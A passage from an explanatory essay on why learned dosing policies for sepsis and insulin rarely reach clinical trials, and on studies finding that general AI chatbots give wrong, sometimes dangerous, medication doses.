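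Some developers may abandon a policy when closer analysis shrinks its apparent benefit. The stroke policy's gain disappeared once its reward took account of how ill patients were on arrival, and the warfarin policy was barely better than a short dosing rule. Both results fit this explanation, but researchers rarely publish a decision to abandon a policy, so nobody knows how often this happens. Zhao wants failed rollouts and unsupported recommendations published for this reason. Until they are, readers can't distinguish a policy that failed an unpublished test from one that was never tested.

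Companies may have little commercial incentive to build these systems. A person with type 1 diabetes wears an insulin pump for years and keeps buying sensors and supplies for it. A sepsis policy would advise on saline and noradrenaline for about three days. Both are cheap and long out of patent, so no drug company profits from better dosing. Hospitals do buy other AI. Doximity, an American professional network for doctors, has sold its AI suite to more than 190 health systems (Landi, 2026, *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*). A company can sell a general assistant without first running a mortality trial. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because companies seldom announce products they decided not to build.

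*Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists incompatible systems, old software and complex workflows among the obstacles to connecting a policy to hospital records. Access to live data is not the whole problem, because prediction alarms also need it and have not stalled. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of software that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. Fewer inpatients died with the automatic calls, although the study shows only an association.

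Dosing advice needs better data than an alarm does. An alarm can work from vital signs and laboratory results, but an insulin adviser has to know the current pump rate and when it last changed. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that medication records often lack precise times or changes in infusion rate. Poor data connections help explain why alarms are ahead of dosing advice. They do not explain why the minority of researchers on the list who had local data ran all of its human tests. Those researchers may have worked closer to the patients.

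**Regulation and liability.** Regulation does not seem to be the bottleneck, because work on most policies stops long before there is anything for a regulator to review, and finished systems with good trial results are not waiting for approval. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, and makers of automated insulin pumps have met strict requirements and accepted the legal risk. Fear of lawsuits may still discourage companies from starting work on a sepsis product, but such decisions would not appear in the literature.

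Very few clinicians have had the chance to refuse a learned policy at the bedside, so distrust cannot be what has kept most policies from being offered. Some intensive-care clinicians ignored the AI Clinician in experiments, but doctors in the two Shanghai insulin trials accepted 90 and 99 per cent of the software's doses. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reports that doctors' use of AI surged in 2026, including for clinical decisions, despite concerns about accuracy. In a survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells drug information to hospitals, 41 per cent of doctors and 37 per cent of nurses reported using AI to check diagnoses or drug interactions. A doctor who uses AI this way might still refuse its advice on a vasopressor, so distrust could become a barrier later.

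The way universities reward researchers best explains why research stops at studies of past patient records. The lack of an agreed target and the size of the trials needed better explain why work on sepsis in particular has stalled, and changing academic rewards would not remove either obstacle.

### Prudent restraint or a benefit withheld

Two of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski and Celi, now question the goal of most sepsis software. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) write that sepsis may be how life ends for a frail patient with several advanced diseases, although it is usually assumed to be an acute illness that doctors can reverse. They argue that current models cannot tell these situations apart, and that historical data based on the assumption that recovery is possible push the models towards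 more aggressive treatment. They draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who wrote in 1976 that medicine had come to treat death as its own failure and that this prolonged suffering.

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival and gives no weight to comfort or to what the patient wanted. A policy trained on it is not rewarded for recommending less treatment when a patient would rather stop.

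Komorowski and colleagues still see uses for AI in sepsis. They would use it to recognise reversible sepsis earlier and time the treatment, and to prompt an earlier conversation about the goals of care when the illness is probably irreversible. The second use could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If doctors stop treating the patients whom software identifies as dying, those patients die and the software looks accurate. Komorowski and colleagues raise this problem, but also ask whether clinicians in some apparent cases had correctly recognised that the patient was dying. Records cannot settle the question, because they do not show what further treatment would have achieved.

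They see an ethical tension in the delay. Withholding AI that improves the treatment of reversible sepsis could cost patients a chance of survival, while using it indiscriminately could prolong suffering. Whether delay does harm depends on whether the particular system works. If a policy cut a mortality of 22.5 per cent by a tenth, withholding it would lead to about 22 avoidable deaths per 1,000 patients, and if it raised mortality by a tenth, withholding it would prevent the same number. Nobody has established from past records which is true of any sepsis policy, so it has been right to keep these policies out of routine care.

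The slow pace of testing is much harder to defend, since eight years was enough time for many silent runs. Komorowski and Celi also belonged to a panel of 22 experts that wants to speed up the safe use of AI in intensive care. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025), the panel calls for a research network that would share and harmonise data across intensive care units, emergency departments and operating rooms, and for changes in education and regulation. Shared data alone may not help much, since MIMIC is already shared and led to 36 studies that went no further than the database. A network would do more good if its hospitals also agreed to run promising policies in silent mode.

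### Doctors already ask chatbots for doses

Learned dosing policies still need trials, but general AI assistants have already reached doctors. Most of their makers avoid medical device rules by stating that the answers do not replace professional advice. People ask these assistants about doses, although nobody built them as dosing systems or trained them on what happened to patients after each dose.

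In October 2026 Doximity published a test in which popular general-purpose models got medication doses wrong, some of them dangerously, while its own dose-checking tool did better. Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, describes the research as part of the company's effort to stand out as large AI firms enter healthcare. Doximity had an interest in the result, so a hospital should not choose a product based on this test.

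Researchers without a competing product have found similar errors. A University of Wisconsin–Madison study examined OpenEvidence, an AI tool that many American doctors use to look up medical research. The tool's mistakes included a dangerously high dose and misread studies, according to the UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026).

*Don't stop the heart*, a 2026 study, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat on potassium replacement, where an overdose can cause cardiac arrest. Average accuracy was 45 per cent. When the researchers supplied the dosing guideline, accuracy rose to 65 per cent and errors fell from 165 to 104, but the potential for harm remained considerable. Newer models may do better. The more lasting finding is that the model's stated confidence was high for every answer, right or wrong, although it rated about three-quarters of the cases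 as highly complex. A doctor therefore could not have used its confidence to decide which doses to check.
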